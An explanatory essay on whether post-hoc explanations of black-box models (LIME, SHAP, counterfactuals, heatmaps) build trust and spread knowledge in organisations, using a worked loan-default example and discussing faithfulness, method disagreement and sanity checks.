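# Do Post-Hoc Explanations of Black-Box Models Build Trust and Spread Knowledge in Organisations?

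## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what is it supposed to achieve?

Post-hoc explanation methods describe a trained machine-learning model's behaviour by identifying which facts about a case raised or lowered the output, or what change in those facts would have altered it. They belong to explainable AI (XAI), the field that builds and tests ways to make model outputs understandable to people. They matter most in work such as lending and medicine, where a person has to act on a model's advice.

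Suppose a bank's model, trained on past loans, puts an applicant's chance of default at 31 per cent, above the bank's limit of 20. A loan officer who sees only that number has little beyond the model's general record to help decide whether to accept or override it. Now suppose the screen also lists reasons. The average applicant has a 12 per cent risk. For this applicant, card balances close to their limits add 11 percentage points, two other loan applications in the past month add 6, a recent change of address adds 4, and a long spell with one employer takes off 2.

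The model and the score have not changed, but the officer can do more with them. The officer may know that the applicant paid off the cards last week, which the data do not yet show. The reasons may look sensible and make the officer more willing to accept the score. The officer may also remember that a cluster of recent loan applications is a warning sign, and tell a colleague.

### Black boxes and readable models

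A black-box model is one whose users cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs, either because the model is too complex or because someone keeps its workings secret. Complexity is the more familiar reason. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, often hundreds, and a deep neural network passes its input through layers that can hold millions of numerical weights. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) counts both among the models that perform well but are opaque. The article describes the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's (DARPA's) research programme, which did much to shape the field.

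An Austrian dispute over secrecy began when a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had used an automated process to rate the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The company did not give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. This seems right in practical terms too, since a customer who received a file of model weights would know no more than before.

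An intrinsically interpretable model is simple enough to read directly, such as a short rule list or a small linear model. One example is a paper scorecard that adds five points for each missed payment and rejects anyone who scores above twenty. A loan officer can recompute the score by hand, so no separate explanation is necessary. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure after training, so it can be wrong about the model it describes. Gunning and Aha call one version of the idea "model induction", which means experimenting with any model as a black box to infer an approximate model that people can understand. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model does, and an approximation will usually be inaccurate somewhere.

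The usual reason for accepting that risk is accuracy. Gunning and Aha saw an inherent tension between performance and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. Their graph of the trade-off is "notional" and plots no measurements. The strength of the tension in a given task matters because a bank that could get nearly the same accuracy from a scorecard would have little need for a black box. Some researchers argue that high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models.

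### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers a single output, such as this applicant's predicted risk of 31 per cent. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all applicants, for instance a chart of how predicted risk rises with card balances. Anyone who hopes to learn from explanations has to distinguish the two, because one local explanation doesn't support a general rule. Card balances might add 6 points to the predicted risk of an applicant with high balances and nothing to that of an applicant with no debts.

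Methods also differ in the access they need. A model-agnostic method requires only running the model on inputs and recording the outputs, so it works on any model, including one whose vendor keeps the inner workings secret. A model-specific method uses those inner workings, such as the weights of a neural network. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, can explain single predictions of any model.

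The list of points on the officer's screen is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For this applicant, the explanation might be that if their card balances had been below half their limits, the predicted risk would have been 19 per cent and the loan would have been approved. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested giving people a similar explanation of how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result.

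### Two chains of claims

The case for post-hoc explanations in organisations rests on two claims, that they build trust and that they spread knowledge. Each claim depends on several steps. For trust, the officer must understand the model because of the explanation, trust the model as a result, use its advice, and make better decisions by doing so. For knowledge, the model must find a relation in the data, the explanation must show it, a person must believe and remember it, and colleagues must adopt it. Researchers can test each step separately, and any step can fail while the others hold.

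| Link | What a test can measure | How the link can fail at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust:** explanation to understanding | Whether the officer can predict the model's score for a new applicant | The officer reads the reasons and predicts no better than before |
| Understanding to trust | Questionnaire answers about confidence in the model | The officer sees that the model leans on something irrelevant, and trusts it less |
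| Trust to reliance | How often the officer changes a decision to match the model | The officer trusts the model, but habit or bank policy settles the matter |
| Reliance to better decisions | The share of correct decisions | The officer follows the model more often, including when it is wrong |
| **Knowledge:** the model finds a relation | Whether the relation holds in fresh data | The relation is an accident of the bank's old records |
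| The explanation shows it | Whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour | The explanation credits the wrong feature |
| A person believes and retains it | Decisions on new cases weeks later, without the model | The officer doubts the relation, or forgets it |
| Colleagues adopt it | Decisions by colleagues who never saw the explanation | The lesson stays with one officer |

DARPA's programme used a similar breakdown. As Gunning and Aha describe it, an explanation first shapes the user's mental model, which here means the user's beliefs about how the AI system behaves. The mental model then affects how well the user performs the task, and the whole process influences trust, which may be appropriate or inappropriate. The evaluators planned different measures for different steps: ratings of how clear and useful an explanation is, predictions of what the system will do next, task performance,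 and an assessment of trust. Gunning and Aha add that an automatic score for explainability would be convenient, but only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps them.

The planned experiments had four conditions. People would do a task using the explainable system with full explanations, partial explanations, or explanations switched off, and a control group would use a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. The condition with explanations switched off matters because a team that builds a new explainable model changes the model as well as adding explanations. Comparing the new model only with the control system could not separate the effects of those two changes.

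### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a model will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, use this narrow sense of confidence and predictability and leave aside the emotional side of trust between people. A model is trustworthy if it does in fact perform well and dependably. Reliance is whether the person follows or overrides the model's advice. It can differ from trust, since an officer might override a model they trust or, when the queue is long, follow one they distrust.

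Appropriate reliance and overreliance are both different from plain trust. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, while overreliance means following it when it is wrong.

Suppose an officer working alone decides 80 of 100 applications correctly, and a poor model gets 65 right. Both are right on 55 applications and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the remaining 35, where the officer is right 25 times and the model 10 times. If the officer defers to the model in one disagreement in five, with no skill in choosing which, the bank makes 77 correct decisions. If persuasive explanations lead the officer to defer in three disagreements in five, the total falls to 71. The officer now trusts the model more, which would count as a success on a questionnaire, but the bank makes six more mistakes per hundred applications.

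If the two sets of figures are swapped, so that the model gets 80 right and the officer 65, the same increase in deference raises the total from 68 to 74. Whether more trust helps therefore depends on how good the model is compared with the person using it. Even then, indiscriminate deference cannot raise the total above the model's own 80. An officer who deferred in exactly those disagreements where the model was right would get 90 right with either model. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model together do better than either does alone. To achieve it, the officer needs explanations that help tell good advice from bad, not just general confidence in the model.

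Atf and Lewis prefer to aim for trustworthiness rather than immediate trust, and they warn that over-reliance without continuing evaluation can bring risks users do not foresee. They also take up a distinction between "trust enforcement", which presents selected data to instil trust, and "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide how far to trust. A bank that showed its officers only the reasons they were likely to agree with would be practising enforcement. Since this might well raise trust scores on questionnaires, it is one reason to be wary of treating those scores as the goal.

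### Knowledge about the model and knowledge about the world

Knowledge transfer happens when a relation the model found in data becomes something people know and can use without the model. An explanation does not deliver this directly, because what it describes is the model. Three statements are easy to run together here:

- The model gives a higher risk score to applicants who have recently applied for other loans.
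- People who have recently applied for other loans default more often.
- Applying for several loans makes people more likely to default.

A faithful explanation supports only the first. The second also requires that the model has picked up a real pattern among borrowers. Suppose that for some years the bank sent its most troubled customers to one branch. The model may then have learned to score applications from that branch as risky, and a perfectly faithful explanation would list the branch as a reason. An officer who concluded that people in that part of town are bad at repaying debts would be wrong, even though the explanation described the model correctly.

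The third statement is about cause and effect, and it needs another kind of evidence, such as an experiment. Atf and Lewis note that most XAI methods are post-hoc and generally do not describe causal relationships. The bank can use a correlation to predict who will default, but an officer who advises customers to stop applying for loans, expecting this to keep them solvent, is relying on a causal claim that the explanation does not support.

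Knowledge about the model is still useful because an officer needs it to judge when to follow the advice, so the trust claim can hold even if no one learns anything new about borrowers. The knowledge claim requires more, since what officers learn must be true of borrowers and the bank must retain it after the model is replaced or the officer leaves. The two aims can also conflict. Reasons that match what officers already believe are likely to reassure them but will teach them little, while a surprising reason can teach them something but may also make them doubt the model.

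### Where the hopes came from

Both hopes are older than modern machine learning. Early AI programs called expert systems reasoned with hand-written rules and could display the rules they had used. MYCIN, a 1970s research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could show which rules had contributed to a diagnosis. A companion program, GUIDON, added tutorial rules to teach students diagnostic strategy. These explanations had the advantage over post-hoc ones of tracing the program's actual reasoning and containing knowledge that came from human experts. Even so, Gunning and Aha judge that they fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is often not a sufficient explanation.

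Models that learn from data performed better than earlier systems but lacked their readable rules. DARPA launched its four-year explainable AI programme in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. The programme's strategies included post-hoc explanation of black boxes, interpretable models, and neural networks that learn more explainable features. One intended user was the intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's many alerts are false alarms. The stated aim was that such people should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because an analyst who trusted every alert would miss the false alarms. Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, quotes a version of the goal without that word, in which users are to "better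 understand, trust, and effectively manage" the systems.

The law gave organisations a further motive to explain decisions. In the European Union, besides the data-protection duty in the Dun & Bradstreet case, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation from organisations that use high-risk AI systems. However, the rules classifying systems as high-risk in fields such as employment and essential services apply only from December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In the United States, lenders must still disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit, under the official interpretation of the consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB. But the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that in May 2025 the agency withdrew its circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms. These duties are owed to the applicant,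 who wants to understand or contest a refusal. An explanation that serves the applicant well may do little to improve the loan officer's judgement or to help the bank learn.

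## How are explanations of a black-box model produced?

People want to know different things about a prediction. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts explanations by whether the user asks why the model gave this output, how to get a different one, or what other cases get a similar one. For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić interviewed four engineers at the chipmaker Infineon. The engineers wanted to know why something happens and, when it goes wrong, where to look for the error. No single technique answers all these questions. Most techniques involve changing the input, running the model again and comparing the outputs.

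The differences are easy to see in a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a bank's model predicts default using only whether an applicant has made late payments and whether they started their job recently.

| Predicted risk of default | Long job tenure | Short job tenure |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 10% | 20% |
| Late payments | 30% | 60% |

One formula gives the same four numbers, if L is 1 for an applicant with late payments, T is 1 for an applicant with short tenure, and both are otherwise 0:

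risk = 10 + 20L + 10T + 20LT

The last term is an interaction, which adds 20 percentage points only when an applicant has both risk factors. This applicant has both, so the model gives 60%, and the bank refuses the application because it is above the 25% limit. The model has only four possible outputs, so a reader can compare each explanation with the whole model, although a model this simple would not need a post-hoc explanation in practice.

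### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple one close to a single case. The method has five steps:

1. Describe the case in terms a person can read. For the applicant these are "late payments" and "short tenure". For a text they might be the words it contains, and for a photograph its "super-pixels", which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
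2. Make variants of the case by switching some of these items off at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record the outputs.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a small linear model to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The fitted model g minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the variants z, where f is the black box and π(z) is the closeness weight. Ribeiro and colleagues use π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original case and the width σ controls how fast the weights fall as D grows. They also cap the number of features in g because people can't take in hundreds of coefficients.

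For the applicant, the possible variants are the four cells of the table. Suppose the unchanged case gets a weight of 1, each variant with one risk factor switched off gets a quarter, and the variant with both switched off gets a sixteenth. The best fit is then

risk ≈ −2.8 + 36L + 26T

so the officer would see 36 points for late payments and 26 for short tenure. This line gives 59.2% for the applicant, very close to the model's 60%. For a person with neither risk factor it gives minus 2.8%, which is impossible, while the model gives 10%. The explanation is good where LIME fitted it and poor further away.

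The coefficients also depend on the width. If all four variants count equally, the fit gives 30 points for late payments and 20 for tenure. If nearly all the weight goes to the closest variants, the coefficients approach 40 and 30. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, and nothing in the bank's data determines which width is right. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME's choice of such settings as heuristic.

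LIME appeals to users who ask "why this output?" because it answers with a short list of features. It also takes fairly little computation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants of the input to explain predictions of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining each prediction of an image network, however, took about ten minutes.

The short list leaves out lower-ranked features beyond the cap and any interaction between the listed ones. It can also miss the real reason for a prediction if the readable description has no term for it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Switching patches of the image on and off cannot reveal that the tone of the whole image matters. If the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, no linear approximation will describe it well. LIME can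 measure how badly its approximation fits the variants it generated, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users that figure.

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* that LIME by default divides a numerical feature such as income into four bins. The coefficient then describes the effect of being in the applicant's income bin, so an officer would be mistaken to read it as the effect of each extra euro.

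### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), proposed by Lundberg and Lee, uses a method from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution pays each employee the average amount they would add to the profit of every group they might join. SHAP treats the features as the employees and the prediction as the profit.

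With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The fraction is the probability that the features added before i are exactly those in S, if all features are added in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when feature i is added, taken over all orders.

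Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | Late payments add | Short tenure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, then short tenure | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 30 points (30% to 60%) |
| Short tenure, then late payments | 40 points (20% to 60%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

The two attributions sum to 50 points, the rise from the starting risk of 10% to the applicant's 60%. This additivity, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, holds for every model and every case. LIME does not guarantee it, and here its coefficients of 36 and 26 sum to 62. Lundberg and Lee also require that a missing feature get zero, and that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They show that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one number per feature,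 only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

This mathematical result is a strong reason to prefer SHAP if a user wants a complete division of the score, but the user may misread the numbers. Removing late payments alone lowers the applicant's risk from 60% to 20%, a fall of 40 points, yet the officer may well read "late payments: 30 points" as meaning that the risk would fall by 30. Similarly, removing short tenure alone lowers the risk by 30 points, although its attribution is 20. These differences arise because SHAP splits the 20-point interaction equally between the two features.

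The attribution chart does not show whether it has split an interaction between factors. Another bank could use a model with no interaction, risk = 10 + 30L + 20T, and this applicant would get the same 60% risk and the same attributions of 30 and 20. Clearing the late payments would bring approval at the original bank, but at the second bank it would leave the risk at 30% and the applicant would still be refused, so officers at the two banks would have to give opposite advice from identical charts.

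A feature can have a positive attribution even when removing it would raise the model's output. Lundberg and Lee used a made-up sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of +1, yet removing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit for such scores, the answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the alternatives. This suggests that Shapley values match how people share out credit, even though they don't reliably predict the effect of changing a feature.

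### Why SHAP needs approximations

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of features. Two features have four combinations, 20 have about a million, and 30 have more than a billion. In practice, software therefore estimates the values. The online textbook chapter *Shapley Values* describes one approach, in which the program puts the features in a random order and draws another case from the data as a donor. It uses the applicant's values for the features before the one of interest and the donor's values for those after it, then records how the output changes when the feature of interest switches from the donor's value to the applicant's. It repeats this many times and averages the changes. Fewer repetitions save time but make the estimate noisier, so two runs can give different numbers for the same applicant.

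Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, uses the same kind of weighted regression as LIME, but derives the weights from the Shapley formula instead of from closeness. In the default-risk example, these weights force the line to pass exactly through 10% for no risk factors and 60% for both, and give equal weight to the two cases with only one factor. The fitted line then assigns the two factors contributions of 30 and 20 percentage points. Other versions use the structure of particular models, such as decision trees, to run much faster, but they work only on those models. Chen and colleagues count 24 algorithms for estimating Shapley values.

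To most users, the outputs of LIME and SHAP look alike. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) consider their interpretation reasonably similar for someone unfamiliar with the mathematics. So an officer shown 36 and 26 on one screen, and 30 and 20 on another, could not tell that the method accounts for the difference.

### The choice of baseline

So far the calculation has compared the applicant with someone who has neither risk factor. This reference point is the baseline, and someone has to choose it. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software substitutes another value, and the attributions depend on that value.

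Suppose that among the bank's past applicants, 60% had neither risk factor, 20% had only late payments, 10% had only short tenure and 10% had both. The model's average prediction for this group is 20%. Here are four SHAP explanations of the same score of 60%:

| Comparison | Starting risk | Late payments | Short tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with neither risk factor | 10% | 30 points | 20 points |
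| A person with late payments only | 30% | 0 points | 30 points |
| All past applicants, marginal method | 20% | 22 points | 18 points |
| All past applicants, conditional method | 20% | 20 points | 20 points |

The zero for late payments is correct, because a feature that has the same value for the applicant and the baseline cannot account for any difference between them. But an officer would be wrong to conclude from it that the model ignores late payments.

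The last two rows differ in how they fill in missing features. The marginal method uses values from all past applicants, while the conditional method uses only those applicants who match on the features already present. In these data, a third of late payers have short tenure, compared with a fifth of all applicants. Because the two features are related, the conditional method shifts some credit between them. It can even give credit to a feature the model does not use. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that had no access to body mass index, yet conditional Shapley values rated the index as important because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure.

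Researchers disagree about which method is right. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an easier approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the better definition, because dropping a feature from a calculation is an intervention rather than an observation. Chen and colleagues find both useful, since marginal values describe how the model computes its output and conditional values describe what information the output reflects. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) treats conditional, interventional and baseline Shapley values as separate quantities, which seems the clearest way to think about them. For the officer deciding whether to trust this score, the marginal method looks more suitable, since it never credits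 a feature the model does not use.

The marginal method mixes one person's features with another's, which can produce impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years at one employer. The model was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. Attacks on LIME and SHAP exploit this weakness.

Even the way a feature is coded can change its attribution. Chen and colleagues describe two equivalent models that predict from height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zero for every feature. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if zero stands for male, but −10 if zero stands for female. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they want researchers to report them next to the results. The bank could do this with a line under the chart reading "compared with the average applicant".

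### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant probably cares less about how the score breaks down than about what would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes giving the applicant a counterfactual, which describes a change, ideally as small as possible, that would have led to a different decision with everything else kept the same. In practice, a program searches for the nearest input whose output falls on the other side of the cut-off.

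For the applicant, long tenure with the same late payments would give a risk of 30%, still above the 25% limit. Removing the late payments instead would give a risk of 20%. The counterfactual explanation is: "If you had had no late payments, the model would have put your risk at 20% and the bank would have approved the loan." From this, the officer learns that removing the late payments alone lowers the risk by 40 points, which the Shapley values did not show.

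The counterfactual depends on the bank's cut-off as well as the model. If the bank accepted risks up to 35%, either change would be enough, so there would be two counterfactuals. At a limit of 15%, the applicant would need both changes. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals where they exist, because the smallest change may be one that a person cannot make. Someone also has to define "smallest" so that a program can compare, say, €2,000 of income with six months in a job.

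A related method, the anchor explanation, lists facts that are enough to keep the decision the same. This applicant's late payments are an anchor for the refusal, because the risk exceeds 25% regardless of job tenure.

A counterfactual leaves out every feature that did not need to change, so the applicant would never learn from it that short tenure adds to the risk. It is also not advice, because it shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there, as Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object in *Algorithmic Recourse*. They propose searching for the smallest set of actions instead, which requires knowledge of causes because actions have side effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) similarly criticises counterfactual methods for ignoring how a change in one feature may cause a change in another. The applicant cannot erase last year's late payments. If a year of punctual payment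 clears the record, job tenure will also have grown by a year, so the new score might be 10% rather than the 20% given by the counterfactual.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They claim only that their counterfactuals describe how the score depends on the inputs, not the causal structure behind it. This is also a practical strength, since the bank can produce counterfactuals without a theory of why people default and without revealing how the model works.

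### Similar cases

Example-based explanations show the user other cases from the data that get a similar result. The officer might see ten earlier applicants with late payments and short tenure, all with predicted risks near 60%. These examples suit people who already reason from past cases, and they let the officer notice differences that the data do not record, such as a hospital stay that caused this applicant's late payments.

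The display might also show that six of the ten went on to default. This is useful evidence about borrowers, but it doesn't explain the model. If only two had defaulted, the officer would have reason to doubt the score but would know no more about how the model produced it.

Examples do not show which shared feature mattered. All ten applicants have both risk factors, so the officer cannot tell whether late payments, tenure or the combination drives the score. With more features, someone must also decide what counts as similar. A program that matched applicants on age and postcode would select different applicants from one that matched them on debts, and both sets could look convincing.

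### Heatmaps

Listing the attributions for a hundred thousand pixels would be useless, so for an image, software paints them over the picture to show the user which regions counted towards the result. LIME does this with super-pixels. When Google's Inception network classified a picture of an acoustic guitar as an electric one, Ribeiro and colleagues' heatmap highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

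Many heatmap methods are model-specific and use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as an input changes. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. The same method works on the default-risk formula if L and T can take values between 0 and 1. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the risk rises with L at a rate of 20 + 20T, which averages 30, and with T at a rate of 10 + 20L, which averages 20. These averages equal the Shapley values here, though the two methods can disagree on other models. Grad-CAM, also common, uses a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map of the regions that support one class.

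A heatmap shows which parts of an image affected a model's output, but the viewer has to infer which property of those parts mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled animals as wolves whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. A heatmap can show that the background mattered, but it would highlight the snow in the same way whether the model responded to snow, brightness or the lack of grass. Pixels that match the baseline get no credit, so a comparison with a black image tends to overlook a dark object even if the model recognised it by its darkness.

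### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn any of these outputs into sentences and answer follow-up questions in the user's preferred terms. There are two quite different ways to use one.

In the simpler arrangement, SHAP or another method produces the numbers and the language model only puts them into words. The explanation can be no more faithful than the numbers, and the wording can make it less faithful. "Late payments account for 30 points of the difference from an applicant with neither risk factor" is accurate. "Paying on time would cut your risk by 30 points" reads better, but it gets the model's output wrong by 10 points and turns an attribution into a promise. A bank can guard against such errors by checking the numbers and verbs in each text against the original output.

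Alternatively, the language model makes the prediction itself and the user asks it why. The reply is also generated text, and it does not necessarily describe the computation that led to the prediction. It may list late payments and short tenure because people usually give such reasons for refusing credit. The officer can test the reply by changing the facts it mentions and running the prediction again, much as LIME and SHAP do automatically. The model can answer almost any question fluently, but without such a test the user has little basis for judging whether the answer is true.

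### Attributions, causes and general rules

An attribution of 30 points for late payments describes the model's output for one applicant relative to a baseline. Many readers mistake such numbers for facts about the world. Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data, not just the model.

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn that the patterns SHAP shows may not be causal. They simulated 10,000 subscribers to a product, so they knew what caused people to renew, then trained a model and applied SHAP. Customers who had reported more bugs got higher predicted renewal, because heavy users both report bugs and renew. Larger discounts went with lower predicted renewal, because salespeople gave them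 to customers who were losing interest. In the simulation, however, a discount made renewal slightly more likely. A manager who read the SHAP results as causal would wrongly conclude that bugs encourage renewal and discounts discourage it.

Those results look odd enough to make people check them, but the advertising result looks plausible. SHAP attributed higher renewals to advertising, as any marketing department would expect, when its true effect was zero. The error arose because the company had spent more on advertising to customers who used the product often or had recently upgraded. Dillon and colleagues recovered the right answer by adjusting for usage and upgrades with a method built for causal questions. This worked only because they knew what to adjust for and had measured it. The same fix would not work for discounts, because the data did not record how much each customer needed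 the product.

At the bank, switching an applicant to automatic payments would change L from 1 to 0 and lower the model's output by 40 points. If low income causes both the late payments and the defaults, the switch might not improve the applicant's ability to repay. Chen and colleagues explain that marginal Shapley values reflect interventions on the numbers entered into the model, not on the things those numbers represent.

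An attribution can mislead even when a feature has no connection to the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood-glucose test for diabetes. Breakfast raises the reading but is unrelated to who has the disease. A high reading after a large breakfast is therefore weaker evidence of diabetes than the same reading after a small one, and a good model will allow for this. The Shapley values then show carbohydrates eaten at breakfast lowering the predicted chance of diabetes. A doctor who read this as cause and effect would recommend large breakfasts. Martin and Haufe's corrected version gives carbohydrates no importance, but it needs a diagram of what causes what, and organisations rarely have one for their own data.

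A single attribution also does not give a general rule. Like the points for card balances earlier, it varies between applicants, and even its sign can change. For example, a linear model might add 2 points of risk for each late payment, at a bank where the average applicant has three. With the average as baseline, an applicant with one late payment gets 2 × (1 − 3) = −4 points. The chart shows late payments reducing this applicant's risk, although every late payment increases risk in the model. Ragodos and colleagues found that such mismatches were common in simulated data, even when the true relationships were linear and the model predicted well.

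They conclude that attributions can suggest hypotheses about the data but cannot confirm them. A semiconductor factory used SHAP in this way, to choose which process changes to test. The loan officer could likewise test the idea that late payments matter more among people new to their jobs. The bank's later records would show whether such borrowers default more often, and a trial of automatic payments would show whether helping them pay on time makes a difference.

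## Can an explanation misdescribe the model it explains?

A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe its model even when it reproduces almost all of the model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), call an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An explanation fails this standard if it gives a reason that played no part in the prediction, or leaves out one that did.

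Fidelity is the share of cases in which a simple model, offered as the explanation, gives the same output as the black box. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone born abroad, and in the bank's records these are exactly the people with less than five years of credit history. The explanation "the model refuses people with a short credit history" matches every decision, yet the model never uses credit history. Only an applicant born abroad with a long history, or one born in the country with a short history, would expose the mistake, and the records contain neither.

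Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that the true importance of each feature is usually unknown in practice. Researchers therefore cannot check an explanation against a correct answer and have had to look for failures indirectly.

### Methods that disagree

When two methods give different reasons for the same prediction, at least one may be misdescribing the model. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms, and 21 had often run into this. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

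The researchers then ran six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on models trained on four datasets. One neural network predicted criminal defendants' risk category from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, produced pixel rankings with a correlation of 0.001.

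Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. In the linear model that adds 2 points of risk for each late payment, the applicant with one late payment got a SHAP value of −4, but the gradient is +2. The gradient measures how much another late payment would change the predicted risk, while the SHAP value compares this applicant with the average. A user who knows what each number measures won't see a conflict between them.

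Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Common reasons for choosing a method were that it was newer or had better theory behind it (33%), that its explanation matched intuition (32%), or that it suited tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition is a particular problem for an organisation that hopes to learn from its model, because it filters out the surprising relations people could learn from. The paper also reports that 86% had no principled way to resolve disagreements at work, but the sample was small (12 of 14 people).

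*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responded by giving developers a way to control, while training a model, how much its explanations disagree. This could spare users some confusion, but it would not show that the explanations are right, since two methods can make the same mistake.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

If a heatmap describes what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. The same was true of Guided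 Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could fit them only by memorising. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although this network had learned nothing general about digits. The method's heatmaps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without any trained model. A doctor might be convinced by a neat outline of a tumour even though an untrained network would have produced much the same picture.

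With Integrated Gradients, the pattern of positive and negative pixels broke down almost as soon as the randomisation began, but a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the heatmap. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so shapes from the image appear in the heatmap regardless of what the network has learned. Visual inspection is therefore a poor way to judge the heatmap.

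The 2018 results don't rule out every use of Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. When the images contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Almost any heatmap will highlight a single object on a blank background, which may be why the original test was so hard to pass. A hospital would do best to repeat the weight test on its own scans and model.

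### A model built to deceive LIME and SHAP

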